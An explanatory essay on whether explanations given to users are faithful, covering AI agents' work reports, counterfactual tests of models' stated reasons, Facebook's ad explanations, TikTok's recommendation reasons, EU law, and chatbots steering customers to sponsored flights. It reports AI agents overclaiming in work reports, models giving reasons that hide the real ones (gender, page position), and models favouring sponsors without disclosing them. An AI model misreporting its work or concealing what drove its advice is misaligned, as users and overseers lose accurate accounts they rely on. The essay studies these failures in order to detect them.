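# Do AI agents' explanations of their behavior tell users the truth?

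## What an explanation to a user is, and what would make it true

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a file system or a payment form, over several steps to reach a user's goal. A chatbot's user can read its answer and judge it, but an agent also acts, for example by editing files, paying for a ticket or sending a message, and many users look only at its report of what it did. That report is often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond those records.

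### Four kinds of account

A user-facing explanation is any account of a system's behavior that its user can see. These accounts come from quite different sources.

The oldest kind of explanation is a template, a sentence that people at a platform write in advance with blanks for software to fill in, such as "Recommended because you searched for direct flights." Displayed reasoning is newer. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and depending on the product a user may see all of it, a summary or nothing. A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action, typically in reply to "why did you do that?". A work report is an agent's message telling the user what it did and achieved.

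A template differs from the other kinds of explanation in who writes it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that research on trust in automation long assumed that someone had designed the information an operator receives, such as a display, a log or an explanation mechanism. With a language-model agent, the process that does the work also writes the work report, so no person chose the report's wording. A template can mislead too, but a person chose its wording and can change it.

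Suppose a user asks an agent to book a direct flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen on a Friday in March. The agent searches a travel site, gets twenty results, six of them direct, buys one for €142, and writes, "I chose the cheapest direct flight." That flight was also the first result on the page. The agent's sentence is partly a work report (what it bought) and partly a self-explanation (why it bought it). If the site had labeled the flight "Recommended for you," that label would have been a template. A user who had the agent's reasoning open might have read something like "the first result is direct and costs €142, good."

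### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that two qualities of an explanation should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They had in mind models that make a single prediction, so faithfulness needs a slightly broader definition for agents. A faithful explanation of an agent's behavior matches what the agent did and what caused it to do so.

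An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, and the reverse. "I took the first result and did not look at the rest" might be faithful, but it would not impress a user. "I chose the cheapest direct flight" is what a sensible traveler hopes to hear, but it would sound just as good if the model had chosen the flight some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a convincing but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

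Jacovi and Goldberg think even a careful reader could not tell a true explanation from one that only sounds reasonable. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its output, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with and end up judging how reasonable it sounds. An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

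Some experimental evidence supports this. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect a later one. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 reason through simple math problems, then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence to see which deletions changed it. Eighty participants were shown four earlier sentences and the changed version of the later one, and had to pick the sentence whose removal caused the change. They picked correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, so they could hardly tell from the text which sentences had affected the later one. This is a narrow test, and I would not conclude from it that readers learn nothing from displayed reasoning. Someone could fail it and still gather, correctly,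 that the model multiplied three sprints by sixty meters.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a more complicated process, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. In the flight case, the agent's choice may have depended mostly on price and partly on the flight's position on the page. "I chose the cheapest" would then be a fair but incomplete summary.

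### What it did, and why it did it

The agent's sentence about the flight contains two claims. The first is that the flight is direct and no other direct flight cost less. The second is that the agent picked this flight because of its price. Checking each claim requires different evidence.

The software around the model usually keeps a log, called an execution trace, of the agent's tool calls and their results. The agent writes its plan and its report but not the trace, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can check both against it. For the claim about the flight, the trace would contain the search, the results page with its twenty prices, and the payment. Anybody with access to it can look for a direct flight under €142.

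A trace still needs to be read with care, because it may also contain text that the agent produced. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates evidence that comes from the agent, such as its reflections and what it typed into a tool, from evidence that the environment returned, such as a tool's output or an error message. If the agent's note in the trace reads "cheapest is €142", that is still only the agent's own claim, whereas the price list from the travel site is independent evidence.

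Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that claims about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", are the ones a reader most needs to check and the ones a log of actions is least able to confirm directly. It helps if the log includes a further action that verified the outcome. A click on "pay" does not establish that the user has a seat, but a confirmation page with a booking number is much stronger evidence. A trace also repeats any errors in what the environment returned, so if the travel site displayed a wrong fare, the trace will contain the wrong fare. Vineis and colleagues state that their method does not assess whether an agent's final answer is correct.

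None of this shows why the agent chose that flight. It was both the cheapest direct flight and the first on the page. The agent could have made the same calls in the same order whether it chose by price or by position, and the two logs would be identical.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents in a mock store that showed eight products in a grid, with their positions shuffled at random. All three models in the main experiment (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favored the top row when everything else was equal, and telling them to ignore position did little to stop this. In a separate test with products that differed only in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest one about 9% of the time when it was only slightly cheaper. These models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents, but the general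 difficulty remains. When two possible causes would lead to the same choice, looking at the choice alone can't show which one produced it. To tell them apart, someone has to change one and hold the other fixed.

### False claims, unsupported claims and omissions

An account can fail a user in three ways, and the flight shows each of them.

"I chose the cheapest direct flight" is false if the results page listed a cheaper direct flight at €129. A statement in an agent's work report is an overclaim when the agent's own trace contradicts it, as it would here.

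Suppose instead that €142 was the lowest direct fare on the page, but the agent wrote "the cheapest direct flight available anywhere" after looking at a single site. That claim may well be true, but it is unsupported because nothing in the record establishes it. Yang and colleagues kept unsupported claims separate from contradicted ones when they sorted reports, and they note that a lack of support does not by itself prove a claim false.

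The last possibility is an omission, where everything the agent wrote is true but it left out something that mattered, such as that the fare excludes a cabin bag or that the top result was a paid advertisement. Omissions are hard to measure because every report leaves out nearly everything. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich remark, a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. A critic therefore needs a standard for what the report should have included. A reasonable standard is whether the user would have acted differently on learning the missing information. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) simplified this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by having the user's request ask for the scope of the work. An agent that then did part of the job without mentioning the rest had left out something the user had explicitly asked for.

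Not all of this counts as lying under the traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives that definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. Someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood therefore does not lie, and neither does someone who merely keeps silent, since they make no statement. A true statement meant to deceive is not a lie either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers use broader definitions that count deliberate withholding as lying, but these still require intent.

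An execution trace does not contain beliefs or intentions, and it is unclear how to infer them for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives two reasons. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. An agent that wrote "cheapest" with a €129 fare on the page may have misread the page, may have produced the kind of sentence that usually closes such a task, or may in some sense have known that the claim was false. The user overpaid by €13 in every case, and Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming does not require deciding which one occurred. A researcher can show that a claim is false without knowing the agent's intent, though intent would matter a good deal for predicting what the agent does next time.

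### Four ways to check

An investigator can know what drives an agent's choice if she controls the situation in which it chooses. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents shop in a web store through software that rewrote pages before the agents saw them. The software could change a price or add a line such as "This product is a best seller!", and the researchers also varied ratings and the order of products. From more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, they estimated how strongly each factor affected the choice. The same kind of test for the flight would need a copy of the travel site on which price and position vary independently, and a few hundred bookings.

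Cherep and colleagues also had another model read the agents' written reasoning and pick out the deciding factors. These factors agreed fairly well with the measured effects, so an agent's stated reasons can reflect what influenced its choice. Where the two might conflict, the researchers trust the experiment. However, the experiment was artificial. The agents chose between two products at a time in a mock store, and the effects may differ in size on a live site.

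A **counterfactual test** starts from an actual decision, changes one input, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If age, traits and skills had determined the choice, it should still have chosen the 26-year-old. None of its explanations in either round mentioned gender.

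Matton and colleagues turn this into a score. For a question $x$ and a concept $C$ in it (age, gender, price), they measure the concept's real effect as

$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, $P(Y\mid x)$ is the spread of the model's answers, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one spread of answers lies from another. Next to this they put the rate at which the model's explanations present the concept as having mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question. An agent that always cites price and never position, while its bookings follow position and ignore price, would score badly.

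For the single booking, a test could raise the fare on the top flight from €142 to €160, so that another direct flight becomes the cheapest. If "I chose the cheapest" was a faithful explanation, the agent will now switch to that other flight. If it buys the top flight again, the explanation gave the wrong reason, even though the flight was the cheapest at €142.

One rerun would prove little, though. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that the same model can answer the same input differently on different runs, that a missing comma can flip an answer, and that edited text may look odd enough to change the model's behavior by itself. These objections are fair, but I think they mostly call for better controls. Repeating each test accounts for the randomness, and making changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the expensive flights at the bottom,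 shows how much the agent's behavior varies anyway.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, generalize the idea by proposing that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In one of their cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve, although an observer relying on that principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

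**Comparing the explanation with the execution trace** takes the fewest resources of any check, and it examines the actual booking instead of a rerun. It can reveal that there was a €129 fare, that the agent searched only one site despite saying "anywhere", and that the fare didn't include a cabin bag, if that was on the page. It does not establish why the agent chose that booking. Someone must also have the trace and read it, and Vineis and colleagues warn that traces are often too long and complex for people without technical training.

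**Inspecting the model's internals.** Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model while it chooses or writes. *MCAIR* (2026) uses this activity to monitor and correct agents that report a task as complete when the trace does not support it. For the flight, an investigator might look for signs that the €129 fare was still represented in the model as it wrote "cheapest", or for how position on the page influenced the choice. This is the only method that looks at the process itself. But it needs access to the model's inner workings, which users of commercial systems do not normally have, and Herrewijnen and colleagues add that interpreting them takes advanced expertise. To learn which internal pattern accompanies a false report, researchers also need reports they already know to be false, which they have to identify from the trace or an experiment.

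## Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" ad explanations

Years before language models could act as agents, Facebook was explaining some of its software's choices to users. Clicking a button labeled "Why am I seeing this?" beside each ad brought up a short explanation built from a template. For example, Facebook told one user that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested whether these explanations were accurate. Normally only Facebook and the advertiser know whom an ad was meant for, so the researchers bought ads themselves.

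### How an ad reached a user

Andreou and colleagues divide the path of an ad into three processes. In data inference, Facebook derived attributes such as "Motherhood" or "New mover" from the pages a user liked, the websites they visited and records from outside companies. In audience selection, an advertiser chose the attributes it wanted people to have and set a bid and a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible. In matching, Facebook ran an auction among the competing campaigns whenever a user was eligible to see an ad, to decide which ads to show.

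The text behind the button covered only audience selection. A separate Ad Preferences page covered data inference by listing attributes that Facebook had assigned to the user. Neither explained matching, which the researchers also left out of their study because its outcome depends on all the competing advertisers and all the available users. Even a perfect explanation behind the button would therefore have covered only what the advertiser asked for, not why the user saw this ad instead of another.

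In the United States, Facebook offered advertisers 614 ready-made attributes of its own for targeting ads, including "new parents" and several political leanings. Data brokers, companies that compile records about people from sources such as voter rolls and supermarkets, supplied 45% of the full list of attributes, including bands of net worth. Advertisers could also upload their customers' email addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook would find the matching accounts.

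### Complete, correct and misleading explanations

To judge the explanations, the researchers first had to define what a good one would contain. They imagine an advertiser who sets this audience:

$$A=(a_1\ \text{AND}\ a_2)\ \text{OR}\ a_3\ \text{OR NOT}\ a_4$$

For example, a travel company selling trips to Australia might use $a_1$ for an interest in koalas, $a_2$ for an interest in kangaroos, $a_3$ for being an Australian who lives abroad, and $a_4$ for having recently taken a long trip. The company wants to reach anyone who likes both animals, is an Australian living abroad, or has not recently taken a long trip. Ines, who is not Australian and has just come back from a long trip, likes koalas, kangaroos and wallabies. She is in the audience only because she likes both koalas and kangaroos.

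An explanation for Ines is **complete** if it includes every attribute in $A$ that applies to her, here koalas and kangaroos. If Facebook mentions only koalas, the explanation is true but incomplete. If a platform instead gave everyone the same explanation, it would need to include all four attributes to be complete.

An explanation is **correct** if the advertiser used every attribute in it. Telling Ines that the company wants people interested in wallabies would be incorrect, since the company never chose wallabies. The researchers call an explanation **misleading** if everything it asserts is right but it says the advertiser *may* also have wanted something the advertiser did not choose. "The company may want to reach people interested in wallabies" would be misleading.

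They needed a separate word for this because about 76% of Facebook's explanations had two parts. The first part used an opening such as "One reason you're seeing this ad" to present an attribute as a fact. The second part began with "There may be other reasons" and listed an age range, a location and sometimes a gender.

This use of "misleading" is narrower than the everyday one. If Facebook told Ines about koalas and she concluded that kangaroos had nothing to do with why she saw the ad, most people would say the explanation misled her, but under these definitions it is only incomplete. Incompleteness, which the previous section called omission, turned out to be much more common than misleading explanations.

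The researchers also checked whether users who fit the same part of the formula get the same explanation (consistency), and whether one user always gets the same explanation for ads with the same targeting (determinism).

### Buying ads to find out

Andreou and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension that recorded each ad a user saw on Facebook and requested its explanation. They recruited 35 people, mostly co-workers and relatives, and over a total of five months collected 26,173 different ads with their explanations. The researchers could see what Facebook's explanations looked like, but they could not check whether the explanations were right because they did not know what settings the advertisers had chosen.

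They therefore ran 135 ad campaigns of their own, in which they chose the settings. The ads were harmless, and each had its own wording so that the researchers could tell which campaign an explanation belonged to. Reaching a few dozen particular people was hard, so they bid €25 per thousand views, where Facebook typically suggested €7 to €8, and aimed many ads at the city of about 150,000 people where most of the volunteers lived. Campaigns with an audience under 20 often failed, so some used an uploaded list of American voters or French phone numbers with the volunteers' details mixed in.

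Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and together they yielded 254 explanations from 14 people.

Fourteen people from the researchers' own circle are a poor sample for estimating how often something happens on Facebook. But a single example is enough to show that the explanations are not always complete, and the researchers rely on this argument. The argument doesn't extend to their conclusions about *how* Facebook picked the attribute it displayed, because those are general rules inferred from a limited number of tests.

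### One reason out of several

Across all 26,173 ads collected, no explanation named more than one attribute. Some of those advertisers may have used only one. But in the researchers' own campaigns, 51 ads required users to have two attributes and 28 required three. The users who received these ads had all the required attributes, yet Facebook named only one each time.

When an ad targeted two attributes of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook named the one that more people had. This held in all 52 explanations from 23 campaigns. For example, the explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games. The order in which the advertiser entered the attributes made no difference in four tests.

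When a campaign used different types of attributes, demographic attributes took precedence over interests, interests over uploaded contact lists, and contact lists over behaviors such as using a particular device. No test contradicted this ranking, but some parts of it have much more support than others. Of the 61 campaigns that mixed types, 36 combined interests with a contact list and only four combined a contact list with behaviors. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people often find behavioral attributes more sensitive than demographic ones. If so, Facebook's explanations tended to leave out the attributes users would most want to know about.

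Facebook's explanations also gave a dishonest advertiser a way to hide a sensitive attribute. Suppose an advertiser wants to target the 2% of users who have some sensitive interest. The advertiser can also require an interest that 95% of users share. If the two interests are unrelated, the ad loses only 5% of its audience, and the explanation mentions only the common interest. Andreou and colleagues suggest adding "all mobile devices", which reaches two billion users. But that attribute is a behavior, and by their own ranking it would probably hide only another behavior. To hide an interest, the advertiser would need a popular interest or a demographic attribute, either of which is easy to find. The researchers describe this as an opportunity for abuse and do not report that any advertiser used it.

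None of the explanations mentioned exclusions. In three campaigns, the researchers used NOT to exclude people with a certain attribute, and the explanations mentioned the uploaded contact list instead. The news organization ProPublica had shown in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people by race from seeing housing ads on Facebook, which is illegal. If exclusions never appeared in explanations, people who received such an ad could not have learned about the exclusion from the button, and the people excluded could not have clicked the button because they never received the ad.

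Explanations were little better when advertisers used attributes from data brokers. In 78 explanations, Facebook told users that they belonged to an audience "based on data provided by" a broker such as Acxiom, without saying whether the data concerned their income, their house or something else. Three test campaigns with Acxiom attributes gave the same result. When an advertiser had uploaded contact details, Facebook told users that they were on a customer list, but not whether the advertiser had supplied their email address, phone number or other details.

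### Locations that nobody had chosen

The second part of the explanations contained a fault that the researchers call misleading. In 65 campaigns, the researchers set no location, but every explanation still included a statement that the advertiser might want to reach adults living in or near a place such as Saarbrücken, Nice or Paris. The place was always where the user was.

The researchers suspect that Facebook filled in the user's current location whenever the advertiser left that setting blank, and do not think the company meant to mislead anyone. The word "may" keeps the explanation from being strictly false, but a user in Nice would reasonably conclude that the advertiser had picked Nice. The user could not tell from the text whether that reason was real or invented.

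The explanations were fairly consistent across users and over time. Of the 65 ads that reached more than one volunteer, 61 had the same explanation for everyone, and in the other four cases the users had different attributes. Of the 12,144 ads that the same person saw more than once, about 3% had different explanations at different times, often only because the location had changed.

### The Ad Preferences page

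The same extension saved each volunteer's Ad Preferences page every day. Facebook listed between 4 and 893 attributes per person, with a median of 153, and nearly all of them were interests. About 4% of the attributes appeared or disappeared on an average day. Facebook showed users no history of these changes, so someone who checked the page on Friday would not find an interest that had been used to target an ad to them on Tuesday and had since disappeared.

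Facebook gave a reason for each interest, but the reasons were usually vague. The researchers collected 9,929 of them and found only five patterns. In the most common one, Facebook told users that they had liked a page related to the interest but did not name the page. About 97% of the reasons were too vague to identify the action behind the interest, so a user who wanted to get rid of an embarrassing interest did not know what to undo.

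The Ad Preferences page was also incomplete. The researchers found 205 attributes that appeared in a person's ad explanations but never on that person's page, though some might have been listed for less than a day and missed by the daily check. The omission of data brokers' attributes is clearer, because none appeared on anyone's page even though the researchers successfully used them to target ads to volunteers. A Facebook representative had told ProPublica that the omission was deliberate because Facebook had not collected the data itself.

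Andreou and colleagues found no false reasons on the page, though they tested this only briefly. They created a new account and used it only to like 22 pages about politics and television. Facebook inferred 27 interests and correctly attributed all of them to liked pages.

### Are short explanations better for users?

Facebook could argue that nobody wants to read a list of twelve targeting attributes. Andreou and colleagues accept much of this. In the slides for their conference talk, they write that incomplete explanations "are not inherently bad" and that users may even prefer them. They also point out that different readers need different things. A regulator looking for discrimination might need every attribute, while a curious user might find such a list overwhelming.

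But a short explanation has to leave things out by some rule, and this defense does not justify the rule Facebook seems to have used. Andreou and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the most important attribute. One is rarity: if 90% of users have $a_1$ and 1% have $a_2$, the user learns far more from $a_2$ about why they in particular got the ad. The other is sensitivity, so that a political leaning would come before an interest in tennis. Among attributes of the same type, Facebook apparently named the most common one. Naming the rarest would have kept the explanation just as short, and the trick of hiding a sensitive attribute behind a common one would no longer have worked.

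Vague explanations aren't much shorter than specific ones either. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), a study of how the video app TikTok selects videos, suggests that a platform could tell users they liked 20 videos tagged #sports among the past 50, so it inferred an interest in sports. This explanation takes one sentence, and users can check it against their memory.

The objection about length is also weaker on a screen than on paper, because a platform can display one line and put the full list behind a link. The rest of the defense depends on what users want and understand, an empirical question that Andreou and colleagues left for later work.

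### Changes at Meta, and an audit of TikTok

Facebook soon changed some of this. In March 2018, a month after the researchers presented their study, it announced that it would stop offering advertisers the data brokers' categories. In July 2019 it announced that the button would show more reasons, including the interests or categories that had matched a user with an ad. In February 2023 Meta, its parent company, added information about how a user's activity may be used by the machine-learning models that help decide which ads to show, which partly explains the matching process.

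These changes address complaints in the 2018 study, so its figures should not be taken to describe Meta's explanations in 2026. But the announcements are evidence of what Meta displays, not of whether it is accurate. A longer list of reasons can still leave out an exclusion or include a location that nobody chose. To check, someone would again have to buy ads and compare the settings with the explanations. That test would reveal less than it did in 2018 if the advertiser sets a very broad audience and leaves the platform's software to find likely buyers, because the advertiser's settings are then a small part of why a given person sees the ad.

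Platforms now explain why they show users ordinary posts, as well as ads. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, studied the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. They used automated accounts and compared TikTok's reasons with the accounts' activity and with information about the videos. TikTok always gave some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, but many of the personal reasons were wrong. For example, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything.

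This is worse than what Andreou and colleagues found at Facebook. Facebook's explanations mostly left things out or hedged with "may", while TikTok flatly stated something false about the user's own past. An attentive user could in principle catch this mistake, since people know whether they have ever written a comment. Few could check a claim that they had "liked" similar videos, because they would have to remember hundreds of likes and guess what TikTok counts as similar.

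The TikTok study, unlike the Facebook campaigns, could not establish that a stated reason that fit the account's behavior was the real one, because Mousavi and colleagues did not control TikTok's recommendation software. They did control the accounts, so they could prove when a stated reason was impossible.

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* estimates that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos TikTok shows a user draw on interests the user has already revealed. The researchers interpret the rest as attempts to discover new interests or to keep people watching. For many of those videos, an honest explanation might be that the platform wanted to see whether the user would like them, which is a reason platforms seldom give.

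It is unclear how long any of these findings will hold. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier studies of TikTok's recommendations and found that their results often held only for a short time, partly because the platform and its content kept changing. The paper did not test TikTok's explanations of its recommendations, but those come from the same changing platform. The 34% figure is good evidence that a large platform displayed false reasons on a large scale around 2024, but it is of little use as an estimate for 2026.

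More recent work on TikTok has looked at control, which is one of the main things an explanation is supposed to give a user. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well accounts could remove an unwanted topic from their feeds. The most effective signal was marking videos "Not Interested", an option the researchers describe as buried in the interface. After accounts stopped sending such signals, the topic filled many of their feeds again. Under those conditions, a user given an accurate explanation would know why the videos kept coming but still have trouble stopping them.

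### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulates explanations of this kind and has applied in full since February 2024. Article 26 requires platforms to let users see that an ad is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. Platforms must also provide "meaningful information" about the "main parameters" that determined who would see the ad and, where applicable, about how to change them. This information must be easy to reach from the ad itself.

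The phrase "main parameters" allows a short explanation, but Facebook's practice in 2018 would be hard to reconcile with it. When an advertiser requires two attributes and the platform names only the more common one, it leaves out the parameter that narrowed the audience most. Article 26 also bans ads that rely on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as health or religion, so if the hidden attribute were of that kind, using it would be a problem too. Article 39 covers exclusions. It requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of their ads, and if an ad was meant for particular groups, the archive must include the main parameters used to select them and to exclude anyone. The archive is more useful to researchers and regulators than to someone looking at an ad on a phone.

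For more consequential decisions, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how.

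The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithfulness, since a plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not satisfy them. The Court also held that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently clear explanation. It suggested that a company might tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. An investigator with access to the system could check such a statement with a counterfactual test.

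Companies often object that such details are trade secrets. Under the ruling, those that do must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use such systems, notes that the article also applies when a person makes the decision with the help of the system's output, unlike the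 GDPR's provision on automated decisions, which covers those made without human involvement.

Article 86 applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. Targeted job ads are on the list, so the article might cover a few ads, if the failure to show someone a job ad counts as a decision with significant effects, but it will not cover most ads. It also doesn't help a traveler whose agent misstated why it chose a flight, because booking a flight is not a listed use.

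On the plain wording of the law, the right in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), also reads the delay as limited to Chapter III.

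However, the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it does not apply until December 2027. An organization that received a request today could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The person asking could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the exceptions if they had wanted to postpone this right too. The second reading fits the text of the Omnibus better, but the wording does not rule out the first.

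## Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

Someone who asks a chatbot which flight to take may not know that money is involved, whereas people who clicked Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button knew they were looking at an ad. The business that runs the chatbot can instruct the model, in text the user never sees, to favor companies that pay a commission. If the chatbot then recommends a paying airline and gives comfort and arrival time as its reasons, both reasons may be true, but the user does not learn about the instruction that made the difference.

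Users can see from an ad's label that somebody paid for it, but not why they were shown that ad. Sponsored advice leaves more unexplained, because users aren't told that payment is a reason for the recommendation.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 language models behave under such an instruction. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model, named three sponsoring airlines and instructed the model to favor them, but not as a strict rule. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. Wu, Liu and colleagues call the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, but at the midpoints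 of those ranges it cost 2.25 times as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline can't explain this. The paper reports no trials without the instruction, so it doesn't show how often the models would recommend the more expensive flight anyway. But the two flights were similar, so there was little other reason to recommend it.

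The customer's apparent wealth mattered too. Some prompts described the customer as, say, a neurosurgeon, and others as a fast-food worker. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the well-off customers and 49% of the others. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures and fitted this formula to their choices:

$$P(\text{sponsored})=\sigma\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

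Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, $w$ is the customer's wealth, $r$ is the site's commission rate, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. A model with a large $\beta$ responds to how much the extra cost would hurt the customer, and one with a large $\gamma$ responds to how much the site would earn. Most models responded to the harm to the customer, and less consistently to the site's earnings. A full explanation of such a recommendation would therefore have to mention both the sponsor and the customer's apparent ability to pay.

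These results cover only which product the models suggested. In one of the two main conditions, the prompt told the models to add nothing to their suggestion, so those replies had no reasons to check.

### What the replies left out

The second experiment is, however, relevant to the explanation. The customer asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor, but the model's list also included a sponsored flight. Suppose the customer asks for KLM at $610, and the assistant replies that Emirates has a flight at $1,340 that leaves a little later. The customer had already chosen, so the most likely reason for mentioning Emirates is the sponsorship.

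Wu and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, judge the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. On average, 65% did not disclose the sponsorship and 21% did not give the price. Besides these omissions, they found no false statements about features such as cost, duration or stops. The system prompt did not tell the models being tested to keep the sponsorship secret, so leaving it out was their default.

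The table compares five models. The last two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, averaged over customer types and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Did not disclose the sponsorship (second experiment) | Did not give its price (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 24% |
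| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favored the sponsor least often in its choices, but it also disclosed the sponsorship least often. Grok 4.1 Fast did both most often. A model that usually serves the customer well can still give an incomplete account of why it mentioned a product. The omission probably did less harm to Claude's customers, because its replies always gave the price and hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the customer wanted. Grok's replies described the sponsored flight more favorably about 95% of the time.

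Regulators already object to websites that hide payments for rankings. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission against LendEDU, a loan comparison website, as an example of a seemingly objective ranking that depended on undisclosed payments.

### A replication, and three ways to get it wrong

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two of the original models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The main result held. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, and all ten did so more often for customers who seemed well-off. In the second experiment, 72% of their replies that mentioned a sponsored flight did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

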